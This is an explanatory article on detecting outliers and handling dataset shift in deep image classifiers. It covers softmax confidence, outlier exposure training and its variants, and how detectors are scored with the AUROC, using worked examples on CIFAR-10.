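# Outlier exposure and dataset shift tests of deep classifiers

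## What it means to test a classifier on unfamiliar data

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers, and engineers set its weights by training it on a large collection of labelled pictures. They then usually measure its accuracy on other pictures from the same collection. These are in-distribution data, meaning they come from the same source and the same classes as the training examples. In everyday use, a classifier may also receive pictures that are out of focus or show things that are not on the list.

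Researchers use two kinds of tests for this situation. In an outlier detection test, they give the classifier inputs that belong to none of its classes (outliers) and check whether a number computed from the network separates these inputs from ordinary ones. In a dataset shift test, they keep the classes but change the pictures by adding noise or blur, switching from photographs to drawings, or collecting new photographs. They then measure how accuracy and confidence change. The literature often uses "out-of-distribution" for both situations, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

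### From pixels to probabilities

A standard classifier for such tests is trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The network receives each 32-by-32-pixel photograph as 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. Its earlier layers turn these into a shorter list of features, and the last layer combines the features into ten numbers called logits, one for each class. A logit can take any value, and a high one means that the features fit that class better than the others.

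The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}$$

The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces a logit of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 148 for dog, 20 for cat and 1 for each of the others, which sum to about 176. Dog gets a probability of 84%, cat gets 11%, and the other eight classes share the remaining 5%.

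The denominator sums over only the ten known classes, so the probabilities add up to 1 for any picture, with no option for "none of these". The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 5 from all ten logits in the example, which leaves dog at 0, cat at −2 and the rest at −5, changes none of the probabilities. A picture that gives little support to any class can therefore be classified as a dog with the same confidence as a perfect picture of one. The 84% is the probability that the picture shows a dog, given that it shows one of the ten classes.

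With $k$ classes, the top probability cannot fall below $1/k$, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For CIFAR-10 that floor is 10%, and the network reaches it only if all ten logits are equal. This seldom happens, because the exponential function magnifies small differences. If one logit is 2 higher than nine equal ones, its class gets 45% of the probability, and if it is 4 higher, its class gets 86%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, its average top probability was 91%.

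### A house number, a pickup truck and a blurred dog

Now take the CIFAR-10 classifier and give it three pictures that differ from its training data in different ways.

The first is a photograph of a house number. CIFAR-10 has no class for digits, and a digit on a wall looks very little like an animal or a vehicle, so the photograph is a far outlier. House numbers are a common choice of outlier because there is a large public dataset of them, Street View House Numbers (SVHN). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs some 40 detection methods under the same conditions, places SVHN in the far group for CIFAR-10, along with textures and scenery.

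A pickup truck is also an outlier for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, even though the dataset has both an automobile class and a truck class. Krizhevsky, who co-created the dataset, explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. (Pickups have their own class in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset whose hundred classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's.) A pickup is a near outlier for this classifier because it closely resembles the vehicles it was trained on. It counts as an outlier only because of the labelling rule, and a person who had never read the rule would reasonably answer "truck".

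Blurring a photograph of a dog changes how the input looks, but its correct class is still one the classifier was trained to recognize. This is called covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The house number and the pickup are examples of semantic shift, in which the input shows a class the classifier was not trained to recognize.

Papers often define semantic and covariate shift in symbols. In *COOkeD* (2025), for example, semantic shift is a change in the label distribution, $P(Y)$, that introduces new classes, and covariate shift is a change in the input distribution, $P(X)$, for known classes. The definition of semantic shift has to mention new classes because a test set with twice the proportion of dogs as the training set also has a different $P(Y)$ but contains no outliers. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled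 Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions and also applies "near" and "far" to covariate shift, according to how much the input statistics have changed.

Papers define near and far outliers differently. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), an outlier is nearer when its class is closer in meaning to the known classes. In *COOkeD*, near outliers differ from the training data only in class, while far outliers also differ in appearance. By that definition, the house number combines semantic and covariate shift, which gives a detector more differences to use. Zhang and colleagues sort outlier datasets by image content for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand classes, they found meaning too ambiguous and sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. That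 is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it makes "near outliers are harder" partly true by construction on ImageNet.

The classifier should flag the house number and the pickup, since no label is right for either, so that a person or a cautious fallback rule can take over. It should label the blurred dog "dog". Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain that as the blur gets worse and the classifier makes more mistakes, its stated confidence should fall to match its accuracy. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Flagging the blurred dog would be an error. Zhang and colleagues observe that a human annotator sorting dogs from cars would not mark an altered dog as unknown, and that systems commonly refuse to predict on flagged inputs, so a needless flag means losing a usable answer.

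The two kinds of test therefore need different evidence. Testers can count errors on blurred photographs of dogs because "dog" is still the correct label. None of the network's labels is correct for a house number, so testers can only check whether the network's output differs from its output on ordinary pictures. Ovadia and colleagues ran both checks on the same CIFAR-10 networks, using blurred and otherwise distorted photographs for the dataset shift test and SVHN's house numbers as the outliers.

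Both kinds of test average a classifier's performance over inputs that nobody tailored to it. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of common distortions. Adversarial examples instead test the worst case, in which an attacker searches for a small change to an image that makes that particular classifier fail.

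### The top probability as an outlier score

A detector computes an outlier score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, which should be higher when the input is more likely to be an outlier. The system flags $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and otherwise keeps the classifier's label. A lower threshold catches more outliers but raises more false alarms. Researchers who want to compare scores without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input (50% is chance).

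The simplest score in wide use comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel. They took the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier gives to its top class, and used its negative as the outlier score:

$$S(x) = -\max_c p_c(x)$$

Using the top probability to detect unfamiliar inputs requires no retraining and no outliers to learn from. It works much better than the 91% confidence on random noise suggests, because detection depends on how inputs rank against each other. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of scenes, its average confidence was 72%, which is meaningless for pictures that fit no class. The AUROC was still 95%, because real CIFAR-10 pictures nearly always got a higher top probability.

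*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already found that a threshold on softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person but which a network labels with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a standard way to run the test. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing datasets as sources of outliers, and the paper's scoring method was still not trivial to beat five years later.

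Nothing in ordinary training teaches a network to assign low confidence to outliers, so it is not obvious why the score works as well as it does. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) puts its performance at 75% to 99%, depending on the dataset and the network. One explanation, which Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) call the familiarity hypothesis in *COSTARR*, is that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of new ones. A house number has no fur, wings or wheels, so no logit rises far above the others and the top probability drops. A pickup has wheels, a cab and a cargo bed, so if the hypothesis is right, its truck logit should be high and the score should fail to flag it as an outlier.

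Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) also gave a theoretical reason for pessimism in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. In networks built from ReLUs, the most common type of artificial neuron, the logits are piecewise linear functions of the input. Far enough out in almost any direction, the logits become linear, the gaps between them keep growing, and the softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%. Real images cannot go infinitely far because pixel values have a fixed range, which may partly explain why benchmark results look better than the theorem would suggest. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* reports that the failure is plain in low-dimensional toy problems, while deep networks on harder tasks have built-in tendencies towards lower confidence away from their training data.

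Results on the running example are decent but well short of reliable. With MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich got an AUROC of 91.8% for SVHN and 87.9% for CIFAR-100, the dataset that contains the pickups. Zhang and colleagues, with a different network and several datasets per group, got 90.7% for far outliers and 88.0% for near ones, a smaller gap than one might expect. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, far outliers were harder to detect, at 77.8% compared with 80.3% for near ones. So at least for this score, near outliers tend to be harder, but not always. Outliers can be harder to detect in text than in images. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on fifteen of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, and its AUROC for posts on the other five was 75%.

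Suppose the classifier gives the house number a top probability of 55%, the blurred dog 60% (correctly, for dog) and the pickup 93% (for truck). If the system flags everything at 70% or below, it correctly flags the house number but wrongly flags the dog and misses the pickup. No threshold gets all three right, because any threshold high enough to flag the pickup also flags the dog, whose top probability is lower.

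Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that using a classifier's confidence to detect outliers confuses two quantities. A low top probability means that the classifier cannot decide among its known classes, which is different from the input belonging to none of them. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects from the class list, so the classifier has good reason to be uncertain about them even though they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these photographs from real outliers using softmax-based scores, the AUROC was only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary ImageNet pictures, and detection fell to roughly chance. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution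 pictures, softmax-based scores accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average.

They hold that no score, MSP or any other, can make a classifier trained only on its own classes good at detecting outliers, because nothing in that training makes the network learn the features that would distinguish them. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 54%. The network computes its logits from those same features, so a score based on logits uses no better information.

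That argument looks right for a network trained on only three classes, but it is weaker when the features come from richer training data. Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer (a newer type of network) already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, and adapted it to CIFAR-10. Plain MSP then separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 97.7%, while the researchers themselves scored about 96% by eye. However, the network's earlier training very probably included images labelled as pickup trucks. Li and colleagues also tested much larger pre-trained networks and found that the problem shrank slowly with scale but did not go away.

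### Where outlier exposure comes in

A network trained only on its own classes sees no outliers during training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds some so that the network can learn what they look like. Alongside the usual labelled pictures, the network trains on a large set of auxiliary outliers, for which it learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes. For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary outliers were miscellaneous small pictures from the web, after the researchers removed any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. The outlier score can still be the negative MSP.

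Outlier exposure is thus a way to train a classifier, and it needs a separate test. A network that trains on pickups as examples of "none of the above", and then flags pickups, has in effect learned an eleventh class. The test should show whether training on random web pictures also makes the network flag house numbers, textures and other things from sources absent from its training. The test outliers, which serve only to measure detection, therefore have to come from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that the training and test outliers shared classes in the first version of OpenOOD, which turned the exercise into ordinary supervised classification. In the later version, they keep the two sets of classes apart. Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the same rule because nobody can list in advance the outliers that a classifier will encounter in real use.

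## How outlier exposure trains a classifier

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For labelled pictures, classifiers nearly always use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If a network gives the class "dog" a probability of 84% for a photograph of a dog, its loss on that photograph is 0.17. If it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30. Outlier exposure keeps this loss for the labelled pictures and adds a second loss for the auxiliary outliers, which have no correct class.

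### The loss on outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues train the network $f$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\right]$$

On the left is the usual loss, averaged over labelled pictures $x$ with their labels $y$. On the right is the loss averaged over auxiliary outliers $x'$, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much they count. $H$ is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $k$ classes the same probability, to the network's output $p$:

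$$H(\mathcal{U}; p) = -\frac{1}{k}\left(\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_k\right)$$

This is the ordinary loss averaged over all $k$ labels, as though the outlier belonged equally to every class. It reaches its minimum, $\ln k$, when the network gives every class the same probability. (Some papers subtract this minimum and call the result a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Subtracting a constant makes no difference to training.)

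$H$ depends on all the probabilities, not only the top one. With three classes, an output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has a loss of 2.03, while (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) has a loss of 3.87 despite the same top probability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tried $-H$ as the outlier score. It detected outliers better than the negative MSP for all four image classifiers they compared, and the gain was largest with many classes.

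Equal probabilities are a sensible target when the classes are about equally common. For unbalanced data, the paper suggests matching the class frequencies instead. The method also works without a softmax, because the outlier loss can be chosen to suit the detector. PixelCNN++, for example, estimates how probable an image is. When trained on CIFAR-10, it gave pictures of house numbers higher probabilities than those from CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that pushes the estimated probability of an outlier well below that of a CIFAR-10 picture.

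### One training step

Hendrycks and colleagues usually start from a network that has finished ordinary training and fine-tune it, which means training it a little longer with small changes to the weights. At each step, the computer runs a batch of labelled pictures and a batch of auxiliary outliers through the network, averages the loss over each batch, and adds $\lambda$ times the outlier average to the labelled average. It then calculates the gradient, the rate at which this total loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

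Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the network responds to an auxiliary outlier, say a photograph of a teapot, with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The loss is 2.03, compared with a minimum of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. For each logit, the gradient of $H$ is the class's probability minus one third. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gradient is

$$0.5 \times (0.57, -0.28, -0.28) = (0.28, -0.14, -0.14)$$

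so the cat logit should fall and the other two should rise. Subtracting this gradient directly from the logits would lower the top probability from 90% to 85%. The gradient vanishes only when all three probabilities are equal.

Now suppose a labelled photograph of a cat produces the same output. Its loss has the gradient (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), so this time the cat logit should rise. The two pictures pull the same weights in opposite directions, so the network can lower both losses only by using features that differ between cats and teapots. Training changes a logit by changing weights in the layers below, which also changes the outputs for pictures in neither batch. Outlier exposure works if the features that separate cats from teapots also lower the network's confidence on a picture of a house number.

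Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. They chose these values using artificial outliers, such as noise and scrambled training pictures, not the test outliers. Fine-tuning an image network usually takes ten epochs (passes through the labelled data), with an initial step size of 0.001, compared with 0.1 in ordinary training. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) reused these settings for *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and report batch sizes of 128 labelled pictures and 256 outliers. With these batch sizes, ten epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures use about a million outliers, a little over 1% of the 80 million web pictures available.

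A network can also train with outliers from the start. After ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.16% of the test pictures. Fine-tuning with outliers left this almost unchanged at 5.27%, while training with outliers from scratch lowered it to 4.26%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the test outliers, the network wrongly flagged 34.9% of ordinary pictures as outliers after ordinary training, 9.5% after fine-tuning and 6.15% after training from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues still mostly fine-tuned, because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more memory.

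### Which auxiliary outliers are useful

The network can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the labelled images from the auxiliary outliers, however narrow, so it need not learn a general idea of unfamiliarity. When Hendrycks and colleagues made auxiliary outliers by adding noise to images, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Similarly, when they used Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers for text, the detectors were weaker unless they first processed the sentences to resemble the training text more closely, probably because the network could otherwise tell the two apart by superficial cues.

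Training on artificial pictures from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, helped only slightly. An earlier method trained a classifier alongside a GAN that produced pictures near the boundary of the known classes, and taught the classifier to be unsure about them. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found that this raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real web pictures, which were also easier to obtain, then raised it to 97.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN method, because they ran it with its default settings, while its inventors had tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier.

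The variety of the outliers also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to pictures from some of CIFAR-100's classes and measured detection by AUPR, a score that takes into account how rare the outliers are. AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes barely helped. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so unless they held the total constant, thirty classes also meant three times as many pictures as ten. Two other results isolate variety better. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its auxiliary outliers were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures but only ten classes, whereas 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked almost as well as the usual million. The levelling off at thirty classes may also reflect CIFAR-100 more than variety in general, since the web pictures gave a CIFAR-10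 classifier an average AUPR of 90.5%.

The auxiliary outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier became much better at flagging emojis and other icons after fine-tuning with miscellaneous web photographs as outliers. However, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test sets but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They suspect that MNIST is too different from natural photographs.

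Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the auxiliary outliers that the network handled worst. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of pure noise images slightly worse.

### Changing the score or the label

Liu and colleagues replace the uniform target with a target for the energy, a number they compute from the logits $z_c$:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

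Energy preserves the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The dog photograph with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros has an energy of −5.17, and subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy to −0.17. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had nearly identical top probabilities, 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy can serve as the outlier score for any trained classifier. For fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues add this loss with a weight of 0.1:

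$$\left(\max(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})\right)^2 + \left(\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))\right)^2$$

With margins of $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, for example, an ordinary picture is penalised only if its energy is above −23, and an outlier only if its energy is below −5. (The paper's lists of candidate margins appear to be swapped, because as printed they would create no gap.) The network may still strongly favour one class for an outlier, as long as its logits are low overall.

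Another option is to give the outliers their own class. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, add an abstention class to the network and label a large, uncurated set of auxiliary outliers with it. The probability of this class can then serve directly as the outlier score. One practical drawback is that this changes the output layer, which outlier exposure leaves as it is. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, adding a class to an already fine-tuned network disrupted its learned features, so the researchers started again from a network trained on ImageNet.

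In object detection, a network draws boxes around things in a scene. Most methods for detecting outliers in this setting score only the boxes the network has already proposed, so they can't recover an object it overlooked. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) instead adds an extra class for outliers, so the network learns to draw boxes around them. The outliers in training were synthetic, but the network also detected real ones.

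Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, keep the original classes but object to the uniform label. In their example, a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks is shown a school bus. The bus resembles a truck much more than a cat, and a target of one third for each class erases that relationship. They instead divide the network's logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1, apply the softmax, and use the result as a softer target. For the teapot's output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), a temperature of 4 gives a target of about (0.51, 0.25, 0.25). With cross-entropy against this target, the gradient for the top logit is 0.39 before weighting, down from 0.57 with the uniform label. Training also adjusts $T$ to balance keeping the target close to uniform against keeping it close to the network's current output.

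For any fixed $T$ above 1, the target is flatter than the original output, so enough steps would still lead to equal probabilities. The temperature therefore seems mainly to control how strongly each step moves the output toward equal probabilities, which may be all the method needs. Wan and colleagues report better detection than plain outlier exposure on all three of their image collections. Much of the gain comes from softening itself. For far outliers on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 81.4% with uniform labels, 85.5% with a fixed temperature of 4.5 and 86.0% with the learned one, although the fixed-temperature results varied a lot between runs.

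### Changing the outliers

Most web pictures are far from the known classes, so they are less useful for training when the outliers that matter are close to those classes. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers of bird species, butterflies, cars and aircraft, and used held-out species and held-out car and aircraft models as test outliers. Fine-tuning on web pictures greatly improved the detection of unrelated objects, such as cars shown to the bird classifier, but not the detection of unknown birds. They saw why in a plot of the network's features, where the web pictures surrounded the region that held the unrelated objects, while the unknown birds were spread over a wider area, many of them next to or inside the clusters of known species.

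Their method, MixOE, fills in the space between by mixing labelled pictures with auxiliary outliers. If $w$ is the share of the labelled picture, the mixed picture and its target are

$$\tilde{x} = w\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-w)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{U}$$

where $y_{\text{in}}$ gives 100% to the correct class. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a blend of 60% dog and 40% web picture has a target of 64% for dog and 4% for each other class. The share varies at random during training, so the network learns to lower its confidence gradually as a picture moves away from the known classes. If $w$ is always 0, MixOE reduces to ordinary outlier exposure. A version that pastes a patch of one picture into the other, in place of blending, did at least as well on average against the unknown species and models.

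MixOE improved detection of the held-out classes on all four tasks and slightly raised accuracy on the known ones. However, its advantage seems limited to certain kinds of task. In Wan and colleagues' tests, which follow the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with MixOE reached an AUROC of 88.7% on near outliers, compared with 94.8% for plain outlier exposure and 88.0% for MSP without outliers. CIFAR-10's classes are broad, so halfway blends may be less relevant there than for bird species.

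Some methods need no auxiliary pictures because they create outliers among the network's features. The best known, Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), fits a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to each class's features and samples points from its thin outer regions. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), real outliers often don't follow such a simple distribution, and some sampled points may overlap with the features of ordinary pictures or fall in irrelevant places.

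Karzanov and Detyniecki look for directions in which the features of a class hardly vary. Moving from the centre of the class in such a direction soon leads to a combination of features that no ordinary picture has. They choose the distance so that the artificial outlier is stranger than 95% to 99% of held-out pictures. Closer outliers would be inseparable from real data, while the network would learn little from farther ones because they would be too easy. Noise and the GAN present the same difficulty, but here the researchers control the distance explicitly.

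### Separating two datasets

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that several of these methods estimate nearly the same thing, though they look quite different. The paper starts from the simplest possible detector, a network that estimates the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that a picture $x$ came from the labelled dataset rather than the auxiliary one. It then works out what each method's loss would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

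With energy margins, the ideal energy depends only on $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ and decreases as this probability increases. With a reject class, the ideal probability of that class is $1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)$. Both methods therefore rank pictures from least to most suspicious in the same order as the simple two-dataset detector. AUROC depends only on this order, so all three would score the same in the ideal case.

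Outlier exposure gives a slightly different result. Its ideal output for class $y$ is

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)}{k}$$

where $p(y\mid x, \text{in})$ is the probability of the class if the picture came from the labelled dataset. The formula follows from the opposing pulls in the training step. Where labelled pictures and outliers look alike, the network can't satisfy both targets, and the lowest average loss is a compromise weighted by how common each is. Suppose there are three classes and a picture has an 80% chance of coming from the labelled dataset, in which case it is a cat with 95% probability. The ideal top probability is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20/3, or about 83%. A lower number could mean either that the picture is probably an outlier or that its class is unclear.

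Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which this ambiguity makes detection fail. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so the best answer for a photograph of the common side is an equal probability for every country. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to give the same answer for them. The MSP then can't separate poker chips from the common sides of coins, although any two-dataset detector could do so easily. For the same reason, outlier exposure doesn't solve the problem that Li and colleagues found with ImageNet photographs of several known objects.

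Including the classifier's own uncertainty can also help, because the test outliers usually differ from the auxiliary ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a reject class and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary pictures. When they scored pictures by the reject class alone, the network accepted only 2.4% of house numbers but 72.0% of CIFAR-100 pictures. When they used the top probability among the known classes instead, these figures were 7.5% and 55.2%, close to those for outlier exposure. They recommend this score as the safest choice when nobody knows what the outliers will be. This score also handles the euro coins, since the poker chips' probability goes to the reject class.

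When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods in the same way, outlier exposure let through 19.5% of outliers, averaged over five combinations of datasets, and a reject class let through between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score. A standard classifier let through 60.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a reject class less competitive, while Thulasidasan and colleagues had proposed it as a new standard for comparison. Their disagreement probably came from training details, since the two methods performed almost equally under the same training.

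The two-dataset detector did better when it shared its layers with the classifier than when it was a separate network. On CIFAR-10, sharing layers also made the classifier's top probability a better outlier score, cutting the share of missed outliers from 53% to 29%. No part of that training rewarded low confidence on outliers, so the improvement must have come from better features. On CIFAR-100, this improvement almost disappeared.

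The analysis also helps explain why noise works poorly as outlier training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that estimating how probable a picture is amounts to separating the labelled data from uniform random noise. Knowing how photographs differ from noise does little to help tell a dog from a pickup truck.

### Transfer to outliers outside the training set

If the auxiliary and test outliers came from the same source, separating two datasets would be the whole task. They don't, and the ideal formulas have little to say about pictures unlike anything in either dataset. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive an upper limit on how badly a trained network can do on outliers from elsewhere. In simplified form, with high probability,

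$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{best achievable loss} \;+\; \alpha L\, W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{aux}}) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

The expected loss is the ordinary loss on the known classes plus $\alpha$ times the outlier loss on the outliers met in use. The best achievable loss is the lowest that any network of this design could reach on the known classes and the auxiliary outliers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the auxiliary outliers to turn them into those met in use. $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change over that distance.

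Collecting more auxiliary outliers from the same source reduces only the sampling error. The distance $W$ stays the same, which fits the finding that 50,000 web pictures worked about as well as a million. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a large $W$ doesn't predict failure. For example, emojis are far from web photographs, but outlier exposure still improved their detection. Calculating $W$ also requires a sample of the outliers that will appear later.

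Wang and colleagues reduce the distance term by training on altered outliers. For each auxiliary outlier, their method searches in small steps for nearby features on which the network does worse, then trains the network to make low-confidence predictions there too. In the ideal version, which covers every distribution of outliers within a radius $\rho$ of the auxiliary one, $W$ shrinks to $W - \rho$, or to zero if the radius is large enough. But a larger radius makes the training task harder and raises the lowest achievable loss.

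In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, their method reduced the share of outliers missed by a CIFAR-100 classifier by 13.5 percentage points compared with plain outlier exposure. Wan and colleagues, who used different auxiliary outliers and a different network, found that the method was ahead on a 200-class subset of ImageNet but behind on CIFAR-10.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, explain the value of variety with a different limit. Many detectors separate the labelled data perfectly from a given set of auxiliary outliers but disagree on other inputs. The limit includes the error of the worst of these detectors on real outliers. Adding a new class of auxiliary outliers rules out the detectors that misclassify it and adds none, so this worst-case error cannot rise.

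They illustrate this with points on a plane, where three clusters represent the known classes. A network trained with ten clusters of outliers flagged only part of the surrounding space, while one trained with a thousand flagged much more. The argument is weaker for real networks because it concerns the worst detector compatible with the data, and training may find a much better one. It also defines one set of outliers as more diverse than another only if it contains everything in the other set and more, so it can't be used to choose between CIFAR-100 and a set of web pictures.

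Because new classes are expensive to collect, Yao and colleagues blend pairs of auxiliary outliers, on the assumption that a mixture of two classes belongs to neither. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) pursues the same goal by extrapolating from the available outliers during training. A blend of a teapot and a chair counts as a new class under Yao and colleagues' definition, but experiments are needed to show whether it brings the training data any closer to a pickup truck.

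## How outlier detection is scored

An outlier detector gives every input a score, and testers summarize thousands of these scores in a few numbers. Accuracy is a poor summary because, if one input in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected it for this reason. They also wanted to avoid choosing a threshold, because the right trade-off between missed outliers and false alarms depends on the application. They therefore used two measures that cover all thresholds, and later papers added measures of performance at a single threshold.

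### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a small test has three outliers, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four in-distribution pictures, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For any threshold $\lambda$, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of in-distribution pictures that it flags:

$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = P(S_{\text{out}} \ge \lambda), \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = P(S_{\text{in}} \ge \lambda)$$

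At a threshold of 0.8, the detector catches one of the three outliers and flags none of the four ordinary pictures. At 0.5, it catches two outliers and wrongly flags one ordinary picture. At 0.35, it catches all three outliers, still with one false alarm.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. In the example, the curve has a height of 1/3 until the FPR reaches 1/4 and a height of 1 after that. The area under it, the AUROC, is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4, or 83%.

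Counting pairs gives the same result. The outlier with a score of 0.9 beats all four ordinary pictures, and the other two outliers beat three each, losing only to the 0.7. That makes 10 wins in 12 pairs, again 83%. In general,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{in}})$$

The two calculations agree because each ordinary picture adds one vertical strip to the area, and the strip's height is the share of outliers that score higher than that picture.

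Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale for AUROC, which they call debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80% to 90% good, 70% to 80% fair, 60% to 70% poor, and anything lower a failure. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fairly compare scores with quite different ranges, such as a top probability and an energy. Its drawback is that it includes thresholds nobody would use, since half of the ROC plot's width covers false alarm rates above 50%.

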